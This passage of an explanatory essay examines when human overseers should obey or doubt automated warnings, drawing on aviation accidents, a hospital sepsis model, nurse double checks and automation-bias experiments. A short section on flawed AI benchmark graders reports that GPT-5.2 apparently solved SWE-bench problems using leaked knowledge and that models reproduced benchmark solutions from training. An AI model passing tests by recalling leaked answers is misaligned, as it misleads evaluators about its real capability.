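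In *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, Pritchett and Hansman (1997) report that pilots in their earlier simulator experiments on parallel approaches did not follow a modified version of TCAS in 40% of cases, and that these cases led to more losses of separation. The pilots seemed to judge collision threats by their own criteria, which were sometimes not good enough.

Pritchett and Hansman then tested a traffic display that showed the criterion behind the alert on twelve people, none of them airline crew. Their reactions tended to be closer to the alert when the display matched it, but for the better of the two alerting methods the effect varied too much to be statistically significant. They also point out that a pilot may check a command and agree with it before complying, which is recorded as obedience even though the check used up some of the time available to respond.

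### A terrain warning dismissed

Crews must also obey terrain warnings at once. On 9 May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight from Jakarta flew into Mount Salak, killing all 45 people aboard. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the terrain warning had first sounded 38 seconds before impact. The crew did not know there were mountains around them, and the captain assumed the warning system's terrain database was at fault and switched the warnings off. In a simulation, the aircraft could clear the mountain if the pilot pulled up within 24 seconds of the first warning.

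The captain's theory could have been true, since databases do contain errors and instruments do fail. But he acted on it without time to test it, when climbing would have been safe and right either way. He could have climbed first and checked the database afterwards, which would have taken a few minutes out of a demonstration flight.

### Conditions for obeying without debate

These cases suggest four conditions under which an overseer should obey a warning at once:

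1. There are only seconds in which to act.
2. A miss is far costlier than a false response.
3. The machine's sensor detects something that the overseer cannot check in time.
4. Another party is making moves that depend on the overseer's response.

The first two explain why even a perfect check may not be worth making. Keep p, F and M from the cost threshold, with a collision as the miss and a needless manoeuvre as the false response, and let d be the probability that the time spent checking turns an avoidable collision into an unavoidable one. Obeying at once costs (1 − p) × F on average. Checking first costs p × d × M, because a perfect check removes every other error. Obeying at once is therefore better when

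d > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

Suppose one command in 1,000 would prevent a collision, and a collision is a million times as bad as a needless climb. Checking the command first is then a mistake if the delay has more than about a one in 1,000 chance of ruining the escape. At Überlingen, a five-second check would have taken a seventh of the time between the command and the collision.

A needless manoeuvre can cause problems. A crew that manoeuvres more than the advisory requires may create a conflict with a third aircraft, and a climb close to landing disrupts the aircraft behind. An advisory can also conflict with a more urgent danger, such as the ground, so ICAO's rule makes an exception where following the advisory would put the aircraft at risk.

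The third condition separates pilots from the air traffic controllers in the last section, who were already watching the traffic. A pilot in cloud or darkness has no comparable view. If overseers can see what the machine detects, and have time to look, requiring them to obey its warning means ignoring useful information.

Under the fourth condition, disobedience becomes more dangerous as other people become more obedient. If two TCAS units tell one crew to climb and another to descend, a crew that does the opposite risks a collision only if the other crew complies. Both Überlingen crews would have been safer if both had disobeyed. But a crew cannot know in time what the other will do, so this does not justify disobedience. Each pilot's obedience is therefore worth most when everyone else can count on it.

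In the EUROCONTROL data, both aircraft received an advisory in only 172 of 1,084 encounters, so this kind of coordination is unusual. But a crew can't safely assume that its own encounter is uncoordinated. German guidance in force before Überlingen already warned that TCAS may coordinate with another aircraft without the pilot knowing.

Not every case needs all four conditions. The captain at Mount Salak should have pulled up even though a mountain does not respond to what the pilot does. The case of the insurer's reviewer from the first section meets none of the conditions. She has time to open the policy document, and it contains the evidence she needs, so requiring her to obey the AI system would protect nobody.

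### Pilots who can see the other aircraft

The best argument for leaving pilots some discretion is that they can look for the other aircraft themselves. In the EUROCONTROL survey, pilots had decided to rely on seeing or avoiding the other aircraft in 45% of the cases where they did not follow an advisory. The study did not accept this as a valid reason. US guidance, as Londner and Moss describe it, is more lenient and lets crews decline to follow an advisory if they definitely have the other aircraft in sight and can ensure safe separation.

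Pilots who override these advisories are probably right most of the time. On parallel approaches, TCAS often warns them about an aircraft that is lining up for the next runway, as planned. But few advisories involve a real collision threat, so a record of harmless overrides, like that of the doctors in Seoul, is poor evidence that pilots can recognise the dangerous case.

A crew may also be looking at the wrong aircraft. At night, pilots can tell the direction of a light but not much about its distance or height. Radar cannot show what a pilot was looking at, so neither EUROCONTROL nor Londner and Moss could measure how often this happens. The Überlingen recordings show how easily it could happen. The controller told the Tupolev's crew about traffic to their right, while the Boeing was on their left. "Where is it?" the captain asked, and the copilot said it was on the left.

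Even a crew that sees the right aircraft may misjudge its path. Fifty-six seconds before the collision, a pilot in the Tupolev said that the other aircraft was in sight, and the navigator later predicted that it would pass beneath them. One crew's good view also doesn't help the crew of the other aircraft. In 2011, a Finnair crew kept descending against a climb command and reported seeing the other aircraft throughout. The other crew had correctly begun to descend, and TCAS then had to order them to climb instead.

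A fair compromise is to set exceptions in advance for types of situation, rather than leave them to the pilot during a warning. EUROCONTROL's survey study already accepts closely spaced runways as a valid reason for not following an advisory. Regulators can examine such an exception using thousands of past approaches, whereas a pilot must judge a single warning in a few seconds.

### Practice and automatic responses

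Rules alone do not produce quick responses. According to the survey, pilots tend to react better in real encounters if their instructors do not announce advisories beforehand in training. Pilots also practise the less common commands too rarely. For example, only about 30% of training sessions include commands to cross the other aircraft's altitude.

If a crew should always obey TCAS, the autopilot could do it for them. Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and flight director, the display that guides a pilot's manual flying. With the autopilot on, the aircraft flies the advisory itself while the crew monitors it and can take over. This removes most of the reaction delay and the risk that a pilot will descend when told to climb. Another Airbus function reduces unnecessary advisories in congested airspace. But the autopilot will follow a false advisory as promptly as a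 true one, so the quality of the altitude data becomes more important.

It also doesn't help a crew whose TCAS gives no commands. SKYbrary's *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* reports that an average of 122 flights a day in core European airspace had TCAS out of service. About 50 aircraft a day flew with it set to give only traffic alerts, so their crews would have heard "traffic, traffic" but no command.

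## When the instrument itself should be doubted

The captain at Mount Salak wrongly blamed his terrain database, but instruments do fail. When a reading is surprising, either something unusual has happened or the measurement is wrong, and the overseer has to compare how likely each is. Suppose an emergency occurs once in a million hours and always produces a certain reading, while a faulty sensor produces the same reading once in 10,000 hours. The odds are then 100 to 1 that the sensor is at fault. The overseer may still be right to respond, because ignoring a real emergency may be far more than 100 times as bad as responding to a faulty sensor.

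Several signs should raise the suspicion of a failed measurement, though each can have another explanation.

| Sign | Why it casts doubt on the measurement | What to keep in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sources disagree | At least one of them must be wrong | The odd one out may be right |
| The reading is physically implausible | No real event could produce it | The overseer may be wrong about what is possible |
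| One sensor feeds the whole verdict | Nothing would reveal that sensor's failure | The sensor may be working perfectly |
| The system is in conditions nobody tested it in | Its good record comes from other conditions | It may still work there |
| The rate of alerts has shifted | Hazards seldom become twice as common overnight | In an epidemic, they do |

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructs the last four and a half minutes from the flight recorders.

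Ice crystals probably blocked the aircraft's Pitot probes, tubes that face into the airflow to measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting and two copilots were in charge. The speed on the left-hand display dropped abruptly from about 275 knots to 60. To lose that much speed even in ten seconds, an airliner would need a braking force greater than its own weight, so the reading could not be true. The copilots were right to doubt it, and one said "we've lost the speeds" eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

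The other copilot, who was flying, had meanwhile pulled the nose up. In the investigators' simulation without his inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. The actual aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, at up to 7,000 feet per minute. At that height an airliner can climb so fast only by losing speed. The altimeter reading was therefore evidence that the aircraft was slowing down, whatever the speed displays showed.

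Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning came on and sounded for 54 seconds. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The warning was correct, but neither copilot ever mentioned it, and the one flying kept pulling the nose up. About fifteen seconds into the warning, all three speed displays were working again and agreed with one another.

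The investigators could not establish whether the copilots disbelieved the warning or never took it in. An altitude alert had been sounding for 34 of the previous 46 seconds, and people under heavy workload can fail to notice even a loud alarm. But doubt about the speeds may well have led the copilots to doubt the warning too. Two very short stall warnings had sounded just after the autopilot disconnected, and BEA thinks they may have made later ones less credible. In 17 similar events on other flights, many crews had also tended to think the stall warning didn't fit the situation.

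Those crews had some reason for this. The investigators studied 13 earlier airspeed failures, and in nine of them a stall warning sounded although the aircraft stayed within safe limits. Turbulence had probably pushed the angle of attack briefly over the threshold. But a warning that lasts 54 seconds, after a steep climb and with the aircraft starting to shake, is much stronger evidence of a stall than a short burst in rough air. Responding to it would also have carried little risk. In five of the 13 earlier events, crews deliberately descended after a stall warning, and none came to harm.

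The copilots doubted their speed readings, but that gave them no reason to doubt the stall warning when it sounded. The warning depends on the angle of attack, which separate sensors measure. A falsely low speed raises the threshold at which the warning sounds, and a measured speed below 60 knots silences it altogether. The ice therefore made the warning less likely to sound and probably cut short the early bursts, which was a reason to distrust the warning's silence.

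That silence soon became misleading. The aircraft's computers reject angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed is below 60 knots, which stops the stall warning. The warning therefore stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall with its nose up. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling back, and it stopped. Anyone who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that pulling back was right.

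Air France and Airbus had seen other signs before the flight. Crews of the airline's A330s and closely related A340s reported nine losses of airspeed readings at high altitude between May 2008 and the end of March 2009, when the first on an A330 occurred. After the accident, the airline found six more in its flight data. In April 2009 Airbus told Air France that probe icing caused by ice crystals was a new phenomenon, which the designers of even the newer replacement probe had not considered. No wind tunnel could reproduce all the conditions that aircraft meet in high cloud. The first batch of replacement probes reached Air France six days before the crash, and none had been fitted to this aircraft.

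In the 13 earlier events, investigators did not find that any crew had applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed, though the companies and regulators had taken some comfort from its existence.

### The unreliable-airspeed procedure

The procedure is still a good model for handling a suspect instrument. Its steps, with the reasons for them, are roughly as follows.

1. Stop relying on the suspect source and on everything that uses it. The crew turns off the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the flight directors, the bars that guide manual flying. On flight 447 the first two disconnected by themselves, but nobody turned off the flight directors. The bars vanished and returned several times, at one point calling for a climb, and the copilot may have followed them.
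2. Fly a known pitch and power. At a given weight and height, the angle of the nose and the engine thrust largely determine the speed, so a pilot can fly safely without seeing it. If safety is at immediate risk, the crew sets values from memory, such as 5 degrees nose-up at cruising height. They then look up the values for level flight in a table.
3. Compare sources. With the aircraft steady, the crew can check each speed display against the speed that those settings should produce, and against the ground speed. Agreement between two displays is not enough, since two iced probes can produce similar speeds that are both too low.
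4. Restore trust selectively. The crew goes back to a source that has passed the comparison and leaves the others off. If none passes, they continue on pitch and power.

Turning off everything that depends on a bad source is harder than it sounds, because the crew has to know what does. For flight 447, the list would have looked like this:

| Instrument | Does it depend on the speed probes? | How to treat it |
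|---|---|---|
| Speed displays | Entirely | Ignore until checked |
| Flight directors | Yes | Turn off |
| Pitch display | No | Fly by it |
| Altimeter | Slightly, with an error of about 330 feet | Trust large changes |
| Ground speed | No | Use for comparison |
| Stall warning | Partly, since a falsely low speed can delay or silence it | Act on its sound, but do not rely on its silence |

Nobody can draw up such a table in the seconds after an autopilot disconnects, so it belongs in training. Air France's training booklet listed the stall warning, along with ground speed and satellite altitude, among the aids to a crew with unreliable speeds. But it warned that false alarms could cause confusion, and left the crew to tell real warnings from false ones. The simulator exercise was set shortly after take-off, in a scenario that triggered no alarms.

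The earlier crews who did not apply the procedure still kept their altitude within about 1,000 feet, apart from deliberate descents. They mostly held a normal pitch, which suggests that the second step accounts for much of the procedure's benefit. An overseer who doubts an instrument needs a safe way to continue without it, and in cruise that meant changing very little.

### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

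In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that could push the nose down automatically if the angle of attack seemed too high. MCAS read only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time and could activate repeatedly on that sensor's data.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, found that a faulty sensor was the only source of data for MCAS, a system that Boeing had not disclosed to the crew. The aircraft had behaved similarly on its previous flight, but that crew's defect report was incomplete, so nobody fixed the fault before flight 610. Someone who rightly doubts an instrument also needs to make sure the next user knows about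 the problem.

In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Its left-hand sensor failed on lift-off, most likely because a bird hit it, according to the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* recounts that the false reading immediately set off a stall warning, along with messages that speed and altitude were unreliable. MCAS later pushed the nose down.

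The stall warning was true on Air France flight 447 and false on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, so a pilot cannot be safe by always believing such warnings or always doubting them. But the Ethiopian warning came from the sensor on one side of the aircraft and began the moment it left the ground, together with other signs of bad data. The Air France warning followed a climb that was bound to use up speed.

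The MAX crews also had less chance to act on their doubts, because they had to stop an automatic command while it was moving the aircraft. A pilot who doubts a warning can wait a moment before responding. Boeing had assumed, following US guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds to a change in flight conditions. The Lion Air pilots took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, and the investigators judged the assumptions about crew response incorrect.

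The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), lists the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue in its review of the aircraft. The redesigned software compares both sensors, according to a passage of the review quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee. A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, but detecting it is enough to stop an automatic command from acting on bad data. On flight 447, however, three speed displays did not protect the crew, because ice could block all the probes at once.

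### The Epic sepsis model

A prediction model can fail as an instrument even when no part of it is broken. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong, Erkin Ötleş and colleagues tested the version then in use on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

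Patients developed sepsis in about 7% of the stays. The model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but it would have missed even more sepsis, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. A better defence is that Epic and the Michigan team had defined sepsis differently, so part of the gap may reflect a disagreement about which patients had it.

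The model's alert rate also shifted when COVID-19 reached 24 US hospitals. Wong and colleagues reported in a second 2021 study that daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, which is about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. COVID-19 causes fever and rapid breathing, which can resemble sepsis, but it can also cause sepsis. The shift was a good reason to examine the alerts, but it was not enough to determine how many were false.

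Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data, so the 2021 results do not measure the current version. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) later found that the original model's scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture were little better than chance. Much of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis came from data that reflected doctors' own suspicions. A doctor who took a high score as confirmation would therefore have been relying partly on her own suspicion rather than on independent evidence. Other tools of this kind could have the same problem.

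### When the answer key is wrong

People who evaluate AI systems also rely on instruments. The instrument is often an automated grader, such as a set of software tests or a list of correct answers, that determines whether a system's output is right. The grader's result is the automated verdict, and the researcher who reads it is the overseer.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. An AI system gets a description of each problem and must change the code to pass hidden tests. When OpenAI built the set in 2024, three experts reviewed each candidate problem, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes overly specific tests that could reject correct solutions.

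The review that produced SWE-bench Verified did not catch every flawed problem. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six software engineers examined each of 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had not consistently solved, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, and this made many valid solutions fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description did not specify. One problem's tests covered three faults, though its description mentioned only one.

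The 59.4% applies only to problems chosen because a model had trouble with them, so it is not the error rate of the whole set. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If an ideal programmer failed all 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so most of the apparent room for improvement may have been faults in the instrument.

An implausibly good result on a flawed test deserves as much scrutiny as an implausibly bad one. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. Its written reasoning on one of them contained information about a later release of the software. All three models that OpenAI probed, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of some problems or solutions from their training.

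OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test for its models' failures, but it published examples that anyone can check. Epoch AI, an independent research group that runs the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, while admitting that it was not perfect either.

Expert-written answers can be wrong too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions, from specialists. Several of the errors first attributed to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turned out to be subtle mistakes in the human solutions, which came to light when the researchers went back to the specialists. After the specialists corrected these, Astra's answers matched in every case, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Two other problems had left a convention open, so more than one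 answer was acceptable.

Whether a disagreement suggests an error by the model or in the answer key depends on how good the model is. Suppose three of the key's 50 original solutions were wrong. Astra would disagree with the key about four times, and the key would be wrong in three of those cases. GLM 5.3, a weaker model, solved only 21 problems when it had web access. It would disagree with the key about 30 times and be right in only about one of those cases. A researcher could reasonably send each of Astra's disagreements back to a specialist, but would waste a lot of time doing the same for GLM.

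Even a very strong model can be confidently wrong, however. Without web access, Astra rejected two sound problems as impossible to solve.

### Testing the reading, the reference answer and the expert

When an expert and a machine disagree, the disagreement is evidence against both. The expert's confidence in her own view doesn't make it the standard for judging the machine, since the physicists who wrote the faulty solutions presumably felt just as confident. If delay is dangerous, she should first do whatever is safest whether she or the machine is wrong, or obey the machine at once if the conditions in the last section apply. After that, it makes sense to start with the easiest check.

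1. Test the reading. Repeat the measurement with a different sensor, and look for a loose connection, a wrong unit or conditions outside the instrument's tested range. With an AI output, check that the grader read the intended answer and that its tests ran properly.
2. Test the reference answer. Check that the question has only one right answer and that the key answers that question. Then ask somebody who has seen neither the key nor the machine's answer to work it out afresh.
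3. Test the expert. Ask what she knew that the machine did not, and whether she had reached her view before seeing its answer. If the matter turns on judgement, get a second opinion from someone who does not know which answer came from the machine.

The insurer's reviewer could do most of this in a few minutes, though busy people may not. If the AI system's answer is that floods are covered and the policy on her screen excludes them, she should check that she has read the answer correctly, opened the customer's current policy, and understood the exclusion, in that order.

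The key and the machine can both be wrong, so a corrected key has to be compared with the machine's answer again. Correcting a key after seeing the machine's answer is also risky, because the expert may look for an error whose correction gives that answer and stop when she finds it. This matters less in physics, where others can check the calculation, than in deciding whether a patient had sepsis.

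Investigating only disagreements can also miss wrong answers that were accepted as correct. OpenAI audited problems that a model had often failed, so its audit was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong solutions. In the physics problems, an answer that matched a faulty key would have counted as correct. Two unrelated mistakes would rarely produce the same unusual number, but some of the specialists had used AI tools to help solve their own problems, and using the same tool can lead to the same mistake. Some of the problems on which expert and machine agree therefore also need to be solved again by someone who uses neither the key nor the same tools.

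## Whether people really check: habits in hospitals and cockpits

Most of the remedies described so far depend on someone checking a second sensor, a patient or a policy document. Airlines and hospitals write such checks into their procedures, and staff often have to sign or call out that they have done them. Researchers who watched people at work found that some checks never take place and many others would not have caught a mistake.

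### Sixty flights from the spare seat

Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, describe 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew and noted every departure from company procedures he could see, however minor. On these flights, one pilot flies while the other monitors the aircraft and the flying pilot, reads out checklists, and calls out certain heights and speeds.

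He recorded 899 deviations, about 15 per flight: 194 in using checklists, 391 in monitoring and 314 in operating the aircraft. Pilots have so many opportunities to deviate that they probably did so in well under 1% of them. Dismukes and Berman were more troubled that the crew, or somebody else such as a controller, caught only 18% of the deviations. The share depended heavily on the kind of deviation:

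| Deviation | Seen | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong autopilot panel setting | 18 | 14 |
| Poor coordination with controllers | 33 | 25 |
| Aircraft system set wrongly | 62 | 32 |
| Required callout late or missing | 211 | 12 |
| Switches set while reading the checklist, not before | 48 | 1 |
| Required verification left out | 113 | 1 |

A wrong autopilot setting soon affects the aircraft's path, and a controller may query a wrong reply, but a skipped verification has no effect that anyone would notice. Similarly, in the row about switches, pilots should set the switches first and then use the checklist to confirm the most important ones. On 48 occasions they set them while reading the checklist, so they covered those items once instead of twice.

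The 18% figure is rough. Some pilots may have noticed a trivial deviation and kept quiet, and a few deviations were sensible, such as delaying a callout to listen to a controller. Berman worked alone, so nobody could test his reliability, and he judged whether pilots had looked at an instrument from the direction their heads were turned. Other researchers, who probably recorded fewer minor deviations, found that crews caught 36% of errors on real flights and 63% in a simulator.

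A missed check usually does no harm. Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences of deviations on 31 of the flights, and 89% had no visible effect. But in August 2005, the crew of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off with the cabin pressurisation set to manual, apparently because maintenance staff had left it that way. The pilots missed the setting while preparing the cockpit and again in the checklists before engine start and after take-off. They apparently mistook the resulting warning for a different one and kept climbing until they passed out. All 121 people aboard died.

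### Double checks of medication

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In an independent double check, the second nurse works from the prescription and the drug, without hearing what the first nurse found. In a primed check, the first nurse reveals some of what they found, for example by holding up a syringe and saying, "Five millilitres, all right?"

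In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these, but the nurses did an independent check for only 36, or 1%. For another 92.5% they did a primed check, in which the first nurse shares information that could influence the second. The rest had an incomplete check or none. An audit that counted only whether two nurses took part would have shown over 90% compliance.

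The primed checks made no detectable difference. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. An error was any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except in timing. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds ratio was 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.21. The interval is wide enough to include a worthwhile benefit, partly because only 231 doses had no full double check.

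Checks had better results when nurses chose to ask for them. Nurses asked a colleague to check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which policy did not require it, and those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the others (adjusted odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95). Only seven of these voluntary checks were independent, so priming cannot be the whole reason compulsory checks did so little. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, perhaps because they were unsure, and a colleague may look harder when someone has a real question. But nurses also asked more often when they were not multitasking, and such differences might explain part of the benefit.

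*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review of 13 studies, found too little evidence to conclude that two checkers are better than one. Of the three good studies, only one linked double checks to fewer errors. Only three of the 13 reported whether the checks were independent, so the disappointing results might be due to how the checks were done rather than to double checking itself.

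In the simulation study *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff typically found or avoided six of the eight planted errors and hazards, but performed only one of the seven steps in the double check. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong and passed it.

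In a randomised trial published in March 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals took part in simulations with planted errors, checking some sets of drugs alone and others in properly independent pairs. The last column below shows what a pair would catch if each nurse were as good as one working alone and their misses were unrelated. For example, nurses alone missed 33.7% of errors, so both would miss 11.4% (0.337²).

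| Nurses | Caught alone | Caught by independent pairs | Expected if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

Experienced nurses got most of the benefit two independent checkers could give. Less experienced nurses got none and may have done slightly worse in pairs, though that difference could be chance. So hiding the first checker's answer from the second doesn't guarantee that their misses are unrelated. Some errors are hard for everyone to see, and some people try less hard when they know a colleague will also check.

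### What people open before accepting a diagnosis

An observer who sees a nurse glance at a syringe cannot tell whether she has read it. Laboratory researchers get somewhat better evidence of checking by hiding the raw data until a participant clicks on it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. For 42 of them, an automated aid diagnosed each fault. They could check the diagnosis by opening tank levels, flow rates and graphs, which stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers had trained them for hours, warned them that the aid was imperfect and told them to check it.

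The students mostly obeyed, opening about 93.5% of the readings they needed. In the main session, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students accepted. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Incomplete checking explains only some of these mistaken acceptances. Eleven of the 18 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, but those who missed it did not. Manzey and colleagues suggest that many of the students who missed it looked at the readings without taking them in. But the others may have slowed down because they had noticed something odd, so telling everyone to look for longer might not help.

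Some students may instead have seen the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway. In a second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation after the wrong diagnosis and asked students what they had looked at and seen. The results suggested that people can wrongly accept a diagnosis because they check incompletely, don't pay attention to data on the screen, or discount contrary evidence.

Records of what people open can show that someone did not check, but not that someone did. For example, an insurer could log whether its reviewers open the policy document before approving an AI system's answer. The log would identify reviewers who never open it, but would not distinguish those who read it from those who only open it.

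### Why checks decay

**Checkers rarely learn that they have missed something.** A cockpit switch is nearly always where it should be, so a pilot who stops looking at it usually gets the same result as before. Dismukes and Berman note that pilots get immediate feedback when they handle the controls badly, but almost none when they monitor badly. Feedback can be scarce even when errors are common. The Sydney nurses' doses contained many errors, but the nurses presumably heard about few of them.

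One remedy is to expose people to failures in training. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, with 23 students and a similar simulation. They warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only about half experienced failures in training, when the aid gave no alarm for two of ten faults. In the main session, 80% of the students who had only been warned overlooked the first fault without an alarm, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. For the second such fault, the figures were 22% and 18%, so a single failure may have taught the first group more than the warning did.

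But the training helped only with the kind of failure it included. Both groups still opened only about 60% of the readings relevant to checking a diagnosis, and about three quarters of all the students later accepted a wrong one. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern, in which students who had encountered wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not check the system more when the aid was silent. Trainers should therefore include every kind of error that matters.

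*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of such research, concludes more pessimistically that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that experts and teams are also susceptible. This fits with the experiments if training can reduce the bias but not remove it. The effect of training may also fade over time, which the experiments were too short to show. Deliberately planted errors can give people already at work similar experience.

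A second nurse who has heard the first nurse say "five millilitres" may look for five millilitres. The evidence for hiding the first answer is weaker than the popularity of this remedy suggests. The 2026 trial compared independent pairs with nurses working alone, not with pairs in which the second nurse knew the first answer, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from hiding it.

Instructions alone are unlikely to get nurses to check independently. The Sydney hospital's policy explained independent checking in detail and included a flow chart, but nurses did it for only 1% of the doses that required it. Software could make the second nurse enter her own calculation before showing her the first nurse's. That seems more promising than another policy, though none of these studies tested it.

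**Nurses who check in pairs share the responsibility.** In the 2026 trial, early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first checker in a pair. Seniority can make this worse. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that double checks caught more errors than single ones but still missed many. In some pairs, one nurse raised a justified concern and the other wrongly reassured her.

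Rank may have had a similar effect in the cockpit. Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9% of the flying first officer's deviations, while first officers caught only 12.1% of the flying captain's. Dismukes and Berman could not tell whether first officers noticed less or were less willing to speak. They recommend that captains begin a flight as some already do, by telling the first officer that the captain will make errors and that the first officer's job is to point them out. This takes little effort, but they had no data on whether it works.

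A hospital can also make one nurse fully responsible and let her ask for help when she wants it. A cancer centre in Singapore that made double checks optional recorded six to eight errors a year before the change and four a year after. Those numbers come from incident reports, which miss most errors, so they rule out little except a large, obvious rise in errors.

**Checking can take as long as the task.** In Sydney, each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or roughly 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles. Even students with no patients waiting skipped more steps when checking was harder. In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when they only had to check two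 readings, but 91.1% when they also had to try out the controls.

The remedy is to require fewer checks and make each one easier. In the alarm experiments described earlier, people readily checked even unreliable alarms when they could open the evidence in a few seconds. Some aircraft have electronic checklists that sense the position of certain switches, so the crew can go straight to whatever remains unset. Only one of the 60 flights had an electronic checklist, which is too few for a comparison. Dismukes and Berman also warn that pilots with these checklists might become less careful about setting the switches in the first place.

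### What if the verdict had been wrong?

A check is real only if the checker would have acted differently had the verdict been wrong. On one of the 60 flights, the captain answered "On" to a checklist item about an air supply that was off. He would have given the same answer if it had been on, so his answer was not evidence of whether it was on or off.

The callout that pilots most commonly miss is "1,000 feet to go". The monitoring pilot should make it as the aircraft nears its assigned altitude, just before an automatic chime sounds. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots missed the call about a third of the time, often because they waited for the chime. But the chime may not sound if someone has set the automation wrongly. A pilot who relies on it will then fail to make the call, which is meant to catch such errors.

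Suppose that one dose in ten is wrong and that nurses never reject a correct one. At the detection rates from the 2026 trial, a dose still has a 3.6% chance of being wrong after one nurse approves it, and a 2.4% chance after two nurses working independently approve it. If the nurse signs without looking, the chance stays at 10%.

Designers can use the test by requiring a response that nobody can give without looking. At one airline, pilots used to answer the checklist item "Pressurization" with "Checked". The airline changed the required response so that pilots had to state the settings of particular controls. Dismukes and Berman suggest going further and having the pilot read out the pressure difference on the gauge. Similarly, the insurer could require its reviewer to copy the policy's sentence about floods before approving an answer about flood cover. If the sentence excludes floods, she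 will probably notice.

Checkers' own accounts of whether they really check are less reliable. The eleven students who opened every reading would probably have said, sincerely, that they would notice a wrong diagnosis. Their failure to do so became clear only when one appeared.

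## How clinicians respond to AI readings, right and wrong

Many radiologists and pathologists now read images alongside an AI system that marks suspicious areas. Some studies suggest that clinicians rely on the AI too little, and others that they rely on it too much. There is evidence of both in breast screening.

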